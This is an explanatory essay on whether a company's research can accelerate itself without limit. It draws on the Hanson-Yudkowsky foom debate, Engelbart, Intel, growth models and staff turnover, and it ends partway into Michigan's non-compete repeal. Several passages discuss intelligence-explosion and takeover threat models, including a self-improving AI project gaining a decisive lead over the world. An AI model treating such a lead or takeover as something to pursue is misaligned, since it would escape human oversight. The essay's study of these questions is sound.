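# Whether a company's research can produce runaway progress, and which incentives would change that

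## Why company research became a test case for runaway progress

Companies do research and development to learn how to do something they cannot yet do, or cannot yet do cheaply enough to sell. Research looks for a new method, material or design, and development turns it into a product that works outside the laboratory. Much of what a company pays for in this work never reaches a customer but stays in the company as a better way of working, such as a simulation that saves a month of bench tests, a library of code, or a trick with the equipment that two technicians know and nobody has written down. A company's know-how stock is everything it knows that makes its research more productive, whether that knowledge is held in people, documents, code or models.

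Part of that stock feeds back into its own growth. Programmers create new programming languages using existing compilers, which turn code into instructions a machine can run. Chip designers check their designs on computers whose chips they or their rivals designed a few years earlier. The firm with the best tools should therefore be the best at making tools, which raises the question of why no such firm has improved faster and faster until it was far ahead of the rest of the economy.

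The loop matters beyond business history because a well-known argument about AI depends on it too. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines would design still better ones. Writers now call the result an intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The logic doesn't depend on software, so it could also apply to companies, but they have existed for centuries without such an explosion.

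### Steady growth and runaway growth

From here on, runaway progress means progress whose growth rate rises as the technology improves, with no growth in inputs from outside. A firm that doubles its research output by hiring twice as many scientists doesn't qualify, because it added inputs. Nor does a firm whose output rises by the same percentage every year, because its growth rate is constant. This is exponential growth, which can produce large gains over time but is also common in savings accounts and whole economies.

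Suppose two firms each start with a research productivity of 1, improving at 5 per cent a year. The steady firm's rate of improvement stays at 5 per cent, while the runaway firm's rate rises in proportion to its productivity because better tools let its toolmakers work faster.

| Year | Steady firm: productivity | Steady firm: growth rate | Runaway firm: productivity | Runaway firm: growth rate |
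|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5% | 1.0 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 5% | 2.0 | 10% |
| 15 | 2.1 | 5% | 4.0 | 20% |
| 19 | 2.6 | 5% | 20 | 100% |

An outsider would have trouble telling the two firms apart for the first decade. By year 19 the runaway firm's next doubling takes only six months, and the formula behind its column reaches infinity in year 20, so something the formula leaves out (energy, materials, the time an experiment takes) has to stop the process first. The steady firm also uses its own tools to improve them, so the common observation that computers already help to design computers does very little to show which kind of progress is happening.

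### UberTool and Engelbart's team

In November 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, presented the problem to readers of the blog Overcoming Bias as an investment decision. His main opponent over the following weeks was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wrote for the same blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their exchange, in which "foom" means a very fast takeoff.

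Hanson started with tools in general. He said one type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. Aid can run in a circle, with A aiding B, B aiding C and C aiding A. If the circle is short and the aid is strong, the whole set can improve quickly for a while. Hanson called these episodes storms. They usually end on their own, and by his count no more than three in human history lasted long enough and spread widely enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

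Hanson then asked his readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists reading a business plan. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that aid one another, and it wants millions to fund a period of rapid mutual improvement. It may sell a few minor patents along the way, but it will keep the main improvements secret and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. It plans to continue until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment. Hanson asked what evidence could establish even that tiny chance.

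Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the firm would have to do something on the scale of the invention of farming or industry, and preferably much larger. He added that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows, because people who believed in such a plan would not behave like an ordinary start-up.

The next day, Hanson discussed a real case: Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, who Hanson thought had come closest to trying the plan. In a 1962 paper, "Augmenting Human Intellect", Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving complex problems of every kind, including how to build better computer systems. In a passage quoted by Nielsen (2015), he describes a whole way of working rather than "isolated clever tricks", with hunches and trial and error alongside better concepts, notation, methods and electronic aids.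 He then led a skilled team that spent years building and using these tools. In 1968 the team showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working mouse, interactive text, video conferencing, email and hypertext, most of which the rest of the world would not use for decades.

Hanson argued that Engelbart's team had the kind of head start in mutually improving tools that would let a small group leave everyone else behind, if any head start could. Engelbart had never claimed that his team would take over the world, and it did not come close to displacing anybody. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. While the team lasted, its tools do not seem to have made its members radically productive, even at improving the tools.

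Hanson thought Engelbart fell short because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights in addition to a few key ones, and the small ones accumulate slowly across a large community of people who build the tools, use them, complain and adjust. Even traveling through time to watch a demonstration of modern software would not, he thought, have helped Engelbart much. Hanson still held this view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), where he described most innovation as many small things with an occasional bigger one, and said that big ideas generally need many small matching ideas before they work. As evidence, he said that the most cited papers in a field collect a fairly small share of all its citations, and that the best locomotive of its day, tracked from about 1800, improved more in small steps than in leaps.

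Engelbart's story is limited evidence because it is a single case, and his team ran out of money, so we don't know what it would have done with more. Hanson's remark about the team's modest productivity is an impression, since nobody measured it. The diagnosis also applies more to small teams than to large companies. If tools need thousands of small insights, a firm with a hundred thousand employees might supply many of them itself, and the evidence from citation counts and locomotives doesn't show whether the insights must come from outside the firm. In 2019, Hanson used the same picture of innovation to conclude that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, a forecast that now looks poor. Still, it was fair of him to ask believers in a sudden AI takeoff why UberTool would be plausible as a small team of AI minds if it is implausible as a company.

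### Yudkowsky's reply: the brains stayed the same

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled ahead of the world, but disagreed about the reason. In his chapter "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", he argued that Engelbart's tools never reached the part of the work that mattered most.

Engelbart was right to be excited about cutting and pasting on a screen, which is easier than retyping a page. But most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and good arguments, and a word processor doesn't make that easier. If Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into working with a typewriter, an expected gain of 20 per cent would shrink to 2 per cent. This applies even more to invention, where the hard part happens in brain processes that people can't observe in themselves or improve with a mouse. Yudkowsky added that Engelbart had pictured users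 as able as himself, and that the tools could not make ordinary users that able. To show what ordinary organizations do with good computers, he gave the example of the Windows Vista shutdown menu. At Microsoft, 43 people had some say in it for over a year, and the result was a couple of hundred lines of undistinguished code.

Hanson had pressed Yudkowsky on whether he really thought an office worker with modern software was only 10 per cent more productive than one with 1950 equipment. Yudkowsky replied that even a 50 per cent gain would not matter for this purpose unless it led to further gains. He compared it to a compiler that optimizes its own code. The compiler then runs faster but is no better at finding optimizations, so a second pass yields nothing.

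The rest of the reply concerns the firm's size relative to the world. If a private improvement makes a company's people 50 per cent more productive, and that leads to further gains of 10 per cent and then 1 per cent, the combined gain is about two-thirds. That is a fine result for a business, but it gives the company no hope of outpacing an outside world with a thousand times as many brains. Most of the progress a company uses also comes from outside. If its own staff produce only 1 per cent of the advances it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in their work speeds up its overall progress by half a per cent, which is too little to notice. In "Total Nano Domination", written the next day, Yudkowsky extended the point to suppliers. Engelbart's group bought its hardware and electricity from others. Whatever it learned about software could not make the hardware better or the electricity cheaper,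 so its improvements could feed back only into the small part of the system it controlled.

All the percentages here are invented for illustration, and Yudkowsky said he was reading heavily between the lines of a single Engelbart paper. His reply does show where he and Hanson disagree. Hanson thinks the obstacle is that useful knowledge comes in small pieces from many people, while Yudkowsky thinks it is that human brains do the decisive work and the firm cannot improve them. Yudkowsky thinks the case would be different for an UberTool that "was itself a mind" and could take over more and more of the thinking now done outside the company. On Hanson's account, even that UberTool would still have to get thousands of small insights from somewhere.

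### Intel's engineers and their computers

A few days later, in "Sustained Strong Recursion", Yudkowsky tried to say more exactly what separates a weak loop from a strong one. He describes a man with a salary of $100,000 who buys a $10,000 bond paying $500 a year. The bond raises his income only once, though he believes he has discovered compound interest. His wealth grows exponentially only if he keeps reinvesting the payments. If he had $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvested four-fifths of the interest, it would grow by 4 per cent a year. That growth still belongs in the steady column of the table above, because runaway growth would require the interest rate to rise as his wealth grew.

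Yudkowsky then applied the test to the chip manufacturer Intel and to Moore's Law, under which computing power doubled about every eighteen months. He asked how much the pace would change if Intel's engineers had computers ten years out of date, or sealed boxes with the power of computers from ten years ahead. He guessed that the doubling time might become seventeen or nineteen months. Computers were on every desk at Intel, but he doubted that computing power was what held the engineers back.

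For contrast, Yudkowsky described a fantasy in which the engineers, and everyone else in the economy, are software running on the chips they design. The first doubling in speed takes eighteen months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months, and the one after that takes four and a half. If *y* is the working time the engineers have experienced and *t* is calendar time, then d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, and the solution, *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), goes to infinity at a finite date *C*. He meant this to show how the growth curve changes shape when engineers run on computers instead of just using them, not as a forecast.

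Hanson objected to the mathematics, arguing that a loop of factors that each encourage the next need not produce accelerating growth, and that the model left out what even the simplest models of economic growth include. He also pointed out that if an equation either is or isn't recursive, it makes no sense to call Engelbart "insufficiently" recursive. Yudkowsky granted that a loop with poor enough returns can be slower than no loop at all, and that Engelbart's problem was one of degree, because each improvement contributed too little to the next.

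Yudkowsky had invited correction from anyone who knew Intel from the inside. A former employee who had spent two years in the company's process engineering replied that faster computers did speed up the work, probably almost in proportion, because engineers relied on heavy simulation to move to each smaller generation of circuits. The former employee guessed that with machines from ten years ahead, a design cycle might run hundreds of times faster, although the physical experiments needed for new manufacturing processes would not speed up. By this account, design cycles had stayed about the same length for years because the extra computing power went into designing chips that had become hundreds of times more complex.

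This is one engineer's recollection and guesswork, but it draws on first-hand experience. The loop at Intel may have been much stronger than Yudkowsky supposed, yet it produced only steady exponential growth because each generation of chips was so much harder to design than the last. Another reader asked how much of Moore's Law came simply from the industry employing more researchers around the world. If much of it did, the chip industry's growth came partly from outside inputs, and the industry was further from runaway progress than the Moore's Law curve suggests.

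### Organizations as minds that improve themselves

In 2012 a newcomer to the forum LessWrong reversed the comparison, arguing that the superhuman, self-improving intelligences people feared from AI already existed in the form of organizations. On this view, an organization includes its computers as well as its staff. It pursues goals, achieves things no individual could, and tries to become smarter by hiring analysts, buying computing power and paying for AI research. The newcomer reasoned that if such entities are the danger, badly motivated organizations today are more worrying than a hypothetical machine.

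Several readers answered that organizations improve themselves in a weaker sense than software could. A program with access to its own code can change how it thinks, while a company can change who works for it and how they are organized, but not how their minds work. The newcomer countered with software firms that write the system they use for tracking bugs and coordinating programmers. When they improve that system, they improve the tool they will use to make the next improvement, and sometimes the system is tracking bugs in itself. Some of the critics conceded that this is a real loop but disputed its strength, because people remained the bottleneck. Training two programmers to understand a body of code takes about twice as much work as training one, since nobody can copy the understanding from one head to the other. By one reader's figures, speech and reading carry perhaps 60 bits of information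 a second, compared with some ten million through the optic nerve.

Others pointed to how organizations have performed so far. One cited Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West's analysis of more than 23,000 publicly traded companies, in which profit per employee fell as the number of employees rose. Another argued that organizations have every reason to become more powerful and have been trying for a long time, so if there were an easy way to do it many times over, some of them would have found it. This is good evidence about companies made of people, but not about companies made of something else, because none of the organizations that have tried were of that kind.

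The exchange that came closest to explaining the failure took place in a 2014 online reading group on *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that surpass human intelligence. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* introduced the week on two routes to such machines, writing intelligent programs by hand and replicating a human brain in detail. Members of the group also replaced "machine" with "company" in Good's sentence and asked what goes wrong. One of them observed that the usual arguments for an AI intelligence explosion never rely on the AI being a program. Anyone who expects the explosion from AI and not from companies therefore needs to explain the difference, though an explanation might not be hard to find.

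The member who gave the fullest answer identified two defects in companies. First, companies cannot copy themselves faithfully, because they consist of people and paper and have nothing like DNA or source code from which someone could build a second company with the same abilities and then modify it. Second, the people in a company have their own interests, so if it began to improve rapidly, they would take the gains for themselves. The member added that Good's loop seems possible if trustworthy software replaces the people, though the company would then simply be an AI with an unusual structure.

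Franchising was the obvious counterexample, since a hamburger chain copies itself thousands of times. Some replied that this works only in a few simple trades where customers value sameness over quality, but others pointed out that accounting firms, offshore drillers and mobile phone networks also reproduce offices and operations on a large scale. A better objection was that Good's argument requires only that each designer be able to make something better than itself, not that it make copies.

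Faithful copying still matters because a firm can build on last year's improvement only if it still has it, rather than because the firm needs to reproduce. But a franchise manual preserves how to run the restaurant, which is very different from how to invent the next one. The people who take the gains need not be treacherous, since being able to resign is enough.

Most of the limits these writers proposed are of three kinds. Employees take know-how with them when they leave, intellectual property protects only part of what the firm discovers, and diminishing returns make each further improvement harder to find. The separate question of incentives is whether a company that could weaken these limits would find it profitable to spend the money required.

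## When research inside one firm would accelerate itself

Departing staff, copying by rivals and ideas that get harder to find all slow a company's research, but in different ways. A steady loss of know-how means a firm must grow larger before its research speeds itself up. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, the firm's research won't speed itself up at any size. A small growth model shows why.

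### Jones's equation inside a company

The model is an illustration based on an equation from growth economics, and its numbers are invented. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), the economist Charles Jones set out to repair theories that predicted faster growth for economies with more researchers, because the record of the industrialized countries did not fit that prediction. In Jones's equation, the technology an economy adds each year is

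*c* × *N*^*L* × *A*^(1 − *b*)

where *N* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology they start from, and *c* is a constant for how productive a researcher is.

Whether research accelerates itself depends largely on two exponents. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, links the first, *L*, to a "stepping-on-toes" effect. Twice as many researchers working at the same time get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, so *L* is at most 1. The other exponent contains *b*, which measures the "fishing-out" effect of people finding the easy ideas first. If *b* were zero, doubling the technology would double what the same researchers add each year, and growth would hold steady. With *b* above zero and a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls over time. Jones explained the steady growth of real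 economies by adding that better technology had supported a larger population, which supplied more researchers.

A company can increase its research input by hiring, without waiting for the population to grow. Let *A* now stand for the firm's stock of know-how and *N* for its research input, and suppose that *N* rises in proportion to *A*^*e*. The exponent *e* is an elasticity, meaning that a one per cent rise in *A* raises *N* by about *e* per cent. Better know-how can raise research input by improving products, which brings in profit to pay for more research, or by automating research work, as when a program replaces a month of a chemist's calculations. Each year the firm also loses a fraction *d* of its know-how, as people leave and old knowledge falls out of use.

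Putting the research input into Jones's equation, dividing by *A* and subtracting the yearly loss gives the growth rate of the stock:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^*m* − *d*, with *m* = *L* × *e* − *b*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *A* | The firm's know-how stock, set to 1 at the start |
| *e* | Percentage rise in research input for each 1% rise in *A* |
| *L* | Percentage rise in new know-how for each 1% rise in research input |
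| *b* | How strongly new know-how gets harder to find as *A* rises |
| *d* | Fraction of the stock the firm loses each year |
| *k* | New know-how per year, as a fraction of the stock, when *A* is 1 |
| *m* | Strength of the feedback through research input, minus the fishing-out effect |

The constant *k* includes everything that stays the same as the firm learns, such as the captured share, which is the part of an innovation's total value that the firm keeps as profit. A firm with a larger captured share has more to spend on research at every level of know-how.

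### Three firms with the same start

Three hypothetical firms have *k* = 0.30 and *d* = 0.10 and differ only in *m*. At first, each adds 30 per cent to its stock and loses 10 per cent, so each grows at 20 per cent a year.

| Year | *m* = −0.5: stock | Growth rate | *m* = 0: stock | Growth rate | *m* = +0.5: stock | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 20% | 1.0 | 20% | 1.0 | 20% |
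| 3 | 1.6 | 13% | 1.8 | 20% | 2.2 | 34% |
| 5 | 2.1 | 11% | 2.7 | 20% | 5.4 | 59% |
| 7 | 2.5 | 9% | 4.1 | 20% | 38 | 175% |

When *m* is negative, additions shrink relative to the stock until they only replace what the firm loses. In this example, that happens at a stock of 9, where the firm adds 0.30 ÷ √9, or 10 per cent, a year and loses the same amount. When *m* is zero, growth stays at 20 per cent a year. When *m* is positive, each gain raises the growth rate. The third firm reaches a stock of 4 after about four and a half years, when it adds 60 per cent a year and loses 10 per cent, so it grows at 50 per cent.

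Ordinary-looking values can put a firm on either side of the threshold. If research output rises in proportion to research input, research input rises in proportion to know-how, and *b* is 0.5, then *m* is +0.5. Halving *L* and doubling *b* changes *m* to −0.5.

### What leakage can and cannot change

If the yearly loss rises to 40 per cent, the firm with *m* = +0.5 shrinks from the start because it adds only 30 per cent, and it adds less as it shrinks. It can grow only if 0.30 × √*A* is more than 0.40, which requires a starting stock above about 1.78. Above that level, the firm accelerates as before. Ord's more general treatment contains a similar requirement, which he calls the positivity condition. Growth must be above zero at every level from the starting point up, or the process never gets to the steep part of the curve.

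The general formula for the threshold is (*d* ÷ *k*)^(1 ÷ *m*). At the original loss of 10 per cent, the threshold was 0.11, so a firm starting with a stock of 1 was already above it. A larger captured share also lowers the threshold. If the firm losing 40 per cent a year could double *k*, it would need a stock of only 0.44.

Suppose that nobody ever leaves the firm with *m* = −0.5 and nothing is forgotten, so that *d* is zero. Its stock of knowledge is no longer capped at 9 and reaches 256 after a century, but by then its growth rate has fallen from 30 per cent to less than 2 and is still falling. Perfect retention gives the firm far more knowledge without bringing it any closer to runaway progress. Constant leakage determines where the threshold lies, but whether acceleration is possible at all depends on how strong the feedback is relative to diminishing returns.

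The second condition can be written in terms of the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times the technology level doubles in the long run for each doubling of research input. In Jones's equation, *r* equals *L* ÷ *b*, and *m* is positive exactly when *e* × *r* is greater than 1. So *r* must be above 1 if a firm's research input grows at the same percentage rate as its know-how, and above 2 if research input grows only half as fast.

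Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition by a more general method in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They draw a technology as a network of arrows, each with its own elasticity. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add up the loops. If the total exceeds 1, progress accelerates even if outside inputs don't grow. For the company here, one loop is the direct help that know-how gives to research (1 − *b*), and the other runs through research input (*L* × *e*). Their sum exceeds 1 exactly when *m* is above zero.

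In a company, *e* is itself found by multiplying the effects of four steps. Better know-how has to improve the product, the better product has to raise sales, the sales have to raise profit, and managers have to spend the profit on research. If each step turns a 1 per cent rise into a 0.8 per cent rise, *e* is only about 0.41. Each step's shortfall looks small, but the firm would need an *r* of nearly 2.5 for its research to accelerate itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, the loops at AI companies are also too weak for this, though they are getting stronger.

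### When profit depends on the lead over rivals

So far, copying by rivals has only lowered *k*, as though the firm kept a smaller but constant share of the value of everything it discovered. In many markets, however, a company's profit depends on its lead over rivals. Suppose rivals match each improvement after one year. A firm whose know-how grows continuously at 20 per cent a year is then always about 22 per cent ahead, however much know-how they all have. If its profit depends only on that lead, profit stops rising with know-how and can't pay for a growing research budget.

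Imitation of this kind lowers *e*, and therefore *m*. The accelerating firm has *L* = 1, *e* = 1 and *b* = 0.5. If copying cuts its *e* to 0.5, *m* is zero and growth is steady. If copying cuts *e* to zero, *m* is −0.5 and the stock stops at 9, like that of the first firm in the table. This is the exception to the rule about leakage, because copying can make acceleration impossible as well as move the threshold.

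Two things limit the damage from copying. First, copying weakens only the route through earnings. Software that does research inside the firm continues to do it even if every competitor has the same software. Second, a fixed delay before rivals catch up is more valuable when progress is fast. A year's lead puts a firm 22 per cent ahead when know-how grows at 20 per cent, but gives it 2.7 times as much know-how as its rivals when the rate is 100 per cent. A firm whose growth accelerated by other means might therefore see its profits start rising again, but the acceleration would have to come first.

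### The time each round takes

The formula behind the table reaches infinity after about eight years, partly because it leaves out the delay between making a gain and putting it back into research. Companies need time to set budgets, hire people, run experiments and sell products. Ord calls the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle its generation time, and thinks models of an intelligence explosion have neglected it.

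If the accelerating firm reinvests once a year, its stock after eight years is 13, compared with more than 3,700 if it reinvests continuously. Growth under yearly reinvestment still accelerates, from 20 per cent in the first year to about 140 per cent in the tenth, so this counts as runaway progress. But the stock never becomes infinite, because the firm completes only a finite number of rounds of reinvestment before any given date. Ord proves that reaching infinity at a finite date requires the rounds to shorten toward zero, quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Rounds that take a year, then half a year, then a third, shorten too slowly. He considers it highly unlikely that anyone could shorten real rounds without limit.

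He also expects acceleration to reach an upper limit and flatten into an S-shaped curve, as exponential growth usually does. Cunningham and colleagues similarly note that the elasticities needn't stay constant, so a firm could have a positive *m* for a few years and then lose it when some input ran short. Neither point settles whether a company could far outgrow the rest of the economy. Even with yearly reinvestment, the firm in the example multiplies its know-how about a thousandfold in twelve years, and a limit reached after that would do little to help its competitors.

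### What the firm has to buy

Like Engelbart's team, any research department depends on outsiders for published science, trained graduates, hardware and electricity. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), Hanson argued that futurists habitually forget this. Small tribes were close to autarky, or self-sufficiency, because they made nearly everything they used, and Hanson suspected that people still picture such units when they imagine the future. Modern wealth comes from places that specialize and trade over long distances, because specialists working near one another get much better at their specialty. Hanson wrote that when regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

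He illustrates the argument with nanotechnology, which would let people manufacture things atom by atom. When he wrote, manufacturing made up about 15 per cent of GDP, and the physical capital used in it about 5 per cent. Control over atoms would directly make only that 5 per cent cheap. Making the rest of manufacturing cheap would also require automating quality control, waste management and recovery from errors, which is a different and much harder invention.

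In this essay, Hanson called a takeover like UberTool's a "local singularity". It would require an area of technology in which progress depends only on advances in that area, which the group can keep producing at will. The area would also have to be powerful enough by itself to let the group take over the world. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology.

The history in the essay is good evidence that isolation is a disadvantage, but the claim about what futurists unconsciously picture is a guess. Hanson also expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single module with humanlike breadth. Large language models have since made that forecast look wrong. But the companies that build those models buy their chips from others and train on text that much of the world wrote, so their success is little evidence that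 self-sufficiency works.

When Hanson posted *Selections from my 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky"* during the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, a commenter raised a stronger objection. The commenter argued that the real concern is a company like Google, which uses what the rest of the world produces but keeps some of what it builds private. Such a company isn't isolated. It gives up the money it could make by selling its private tools, and it can absorb that cost a little at a time.

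If suppliers improve their products for their own reasons, the firm's research speeds up, but this isn't runaway progress in the growth model because the input is growing outside the firm. The firm can also use profit from its own know-how to buy more of what suppliers already offer. Those purchases are part of the loop and contribute to *e*. Dependence on suppliers therefore doesn't rule out acceleration, provided the firm can keep buying more without driving up the price.

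### Hoffman's choice between self-improvement and trade

In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, the blogger Ben Hoffman worked out this case for an AI project. The project needs hardware, which it can buy, and software, which it has to write itself. At each moment it divides its effort between improving the software and earning money for hardware. Both activities yield results in proportion to the effort put into them, and the price of hardware stays fixed. The AI's intelligence is *S*^α × *H*^β, where *S* is software, *H* is hardware, and the exponents α and β measure how much each input contributes.

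To increase intelligence fastest, the project should give software a share α ÷ (α + β) of its effort. If the two exponents are equal, it spends half its effort on itself and half working for money. Software and hardware then grow in step, and the sum of the exponents determines the kind of growth:

| α + β | Growth |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Polynomial: intelligence keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls |
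| Equal to 1 | Exponential: the growth rate stays constant |
| Above 1 | Explosive: the equation reaches infinity at a finite date |

If both exponents are 0.6, doubling both inputs makes the AI about 2.3 times as intelligent, so the next doubling comes sooner. If both are 0.4, the AI becomes only about 1.7 times as intelligent, and the next doubling takes longer. The three cases apply only if intelligence equals the product itself. In Hoffman's first example, intelligence is the logarithm of software times hardware. The half-and-half split still holds there, but growth slows because each doubling of the inputs adds only a fixed amount of intelligence.

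On these assumptions, an AI that spends half its effort in the market can still accelerate without limit, so trading with the economy doesn't by itself hold a project to the economy's pace. Outside funding can also change how the AI should divide its effort. With equal exponents, once borrowed money makes up more than half of the project's resources, the AI does best to pay for hardware only with borrowed money and spend all its own effort on software.

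The assumption of a fixed chip price is doubtful. A small project can buy chips at the going rate, but one whose orders approach the output of the world's chip factories will push the price up or have to wait for new factories. Hoffman's project also always finds customers who will pay as much for the next hour of work as for the last, which becomes less plausible as the project grows. Hanson's argument therefore applies again once a firm far outgrows the rest of the economy, because purchases can sustain the loop only while the firm is small compared with its markets.

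### One firm or a whole industry

Hoffman also pointed out that a single winner is unlikely if AI projects share or license their algorithms, since others could then build a leading AI whenever it was profitable. If they keep their advances secret, the leading project could gain a substantial lead. This concerns who accelerates, which is a separate question from whether anyone does.

In 2013 Yudkowsky asked why, if knowledge makes further knowledge easier to produce, the most advanced economy isn't pulling further and further ahead. He answered that improvements soon spread to other countries. China was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia at about 3, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. Early human ancestors, by contrast, steadily pulled ahead of chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements didn't spread to the chimpanzee population.

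Leakage that holds back a leading firm may speed up its industry. In the earlier example, a firm with *m* = +0.5 that loses 40 per cent of its know-how a year shrinks from a starting stock of 1. If it belongs to an industry of identical firms, and three-quarters of what each one loses reaches the others when engineers change jobs, each firm loses 40 per cent and gains 30, for a net loss of 10 per cent. The threshold falls from 1.78 to 0.11, which is below the starting stock, so all the firms accelerate together. The industry then has runaway progress, although no firm has it on its own, because each depends on know-how from the others.

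This example makes leakage look more favorable because it leaves research budgets unchanged. If copying passes the gains to customers, *k* or *e* falls for every firm, and the industry may lose more from reduced research funding than it gains from shared know-how. *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* (Bessen and Maskin, 2009) describes conditions under which even the inventor can still benefit from sharing. Each invention must build on the one before, and each potential inventor must follow a different line of research. A rival who copies today may then supply the step that the original inventor builds on tomorrow, so imitation can raise the inventor's expected profit. This theoretical result applies to an industry only to the extent that its firms explore different lines.

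Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion would stay inside one project if there were few leading projects, they published little, and their designs differed so much that one project's code was useless to another. He thought it would spread if projects could easily use one another's improvements and the inventor gained more by selling an improvement widely than by using it alone. He expected it to stay inside one project, mainly because he expected the returns to be large enough to make a lead of a few days decisive. But he conceded that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their authors shared algorithms, and he took the possibility of spread more seriously as a result.

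Some of the feedback loops that could accelerate research extend beyond any one company. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one research sector help the others and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome diminishing returns. In one simulation, that happens within six years of fully automating software research, with only 5 per cent automation in the other sectors. An economy could meet this condition even if no company in it met the equivalent condition on its own, because much of the benefit a firm gets from its discoveries would reach it through products made by others.

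## Staff turnover and the loss of know-how

In the growth model, a firm lost a fixed fraction of its know-how every year. Departing staff are the most obvious cause, but a resignation may do a firm great harm or almost none, depending on who else knows what the leaver knew and where the leaver goes next.

### What a researcher takes along

A research project leaves behind code, reports and perhaps a patent. The people who did the work also know things that aren't in any of these, such as which settings stabilize an experiment or which abandoned approach is worth retrying. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, calls this tacit knowledge and distinguishes it from the formal idea behind an innovation, which anyone can now send around the world in a second. The skill of developing the idea and making it work spreads best when the people who have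 it change jobs.

When an engineer leaves a chip-design team for a competitor, the old employer loses whatever only that engineer knew. It keeps what colleagues also know, but the competitor now employs someone who can explain it. The competitor gains only the knowledge that it didn't already have and can use. Some of the engineer's knowledge, such as how to work with a particular colleague, is no longer useful to anyone. A departure can therefore destroy some of the firm's know-how, copy some to a rival, or do both. Copying narrows the firm's lead even though it doesn't reduce the firm's own stock of know-how.

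The engineer can also cost the employer money by staying. An offer from a competitor is a good reason to ask for a raise, and the better a firm's private methods are, the more a competitor will pay for someone who knows them. Salaries can then rise with the firm's know-how. The number of researchers a firm can afford is its budget divided by their pay, so if 1 per cent more know-how raises the budget by 1 per cent and salaries by half a per cent, the firm can hire only about half a per cent more researchers. In the growth model, that cuts *e* from 1 to 0.5, which reduces the accelerating firm to steady growth, just as copying by rivals did. The threat of resignation can therefore rule out acceleration at any size, which a constant rate of resignation can't do.

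There is some evidence that being able to leave a job raises pay. In the University of Michigan's *Locked in*, Jagadeesh Sivadasan and colleagues compared American states that let employers forbid staff to join a competitor with states that don't. High-tech workers in the states that allow such bans earned less and stayed longer in their jobs. This doesn't show that pay rises in step with a firm's know-how, so the half per cent above is only an illustration.

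### What a death costs the people left behind

Measuring only the know-how destroyed by departures requires researchers who leave without joining a rival. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, linked American patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared the past collaborators of the two groups, about 14,000 people for each group.

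Eight years after an inventor's death, the surviving collaborators earned about $7,000 a year less than they otherwise would have, a loss of 4 per cent. Their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15 per cent lower. The gap opened gradually and didn't close, so a few months of disrupted work can't explain it. It was larger for pairs who had worked together intensively. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that collaborators build up an ability to invent together over several projects that neither can easily rebuild with someone else.

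The damage was confined to the team. Inventors at the same employer who had never shared a patent with the person who died patented slightly more, perhaps because they took over some of the work or were next in line for promotion. On average, each of the dead inventors had three collaborators in the sample. If each collaborator loses 15 per cent of their output, the combined loss is nearly half of one inventor's output, on top of what the dead inventor would have produced. A firm can hire a replacement for the inventor, but the collaborators' lost output takes years to recover. This estimate is rough, because some of the collaborators worked elsewhere and Jaravel and colleagues tracked individuals rather than whole research departments.

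A rival that hires the whole team avoids this loss. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye found that bankruptcies break up teams of American inventors, and that inventors who had depended on their team then produced fewer and less influential patents. But former collaborators often moved to the same new employer, and inventors who moved together became more productive. A group departure is the worst case for the firm they leave, because a rival gets its know-how intact.

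### Michigan's accidental experiment

Firms have long used non-compete agreements to retain staff. An employee who signs one promises not to work for a competitor, or start one, for a year or two after leaving. These agreements are easier to enforce than promises to keep secrets, because an employer can easily find out where a former employee works but not what they say there.

Michigan had banned non-competes since 1905. In March 1985 the state legislature repealed the ban along with a group of old antitrust statutes, apparently without noticing. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis don't mention the ban, and a Michigan lawyer later recalled that "we were not even thinking about noncompete language". Because no one had planned the change, it was probably not a response to something already happening among Michigan's inventors.

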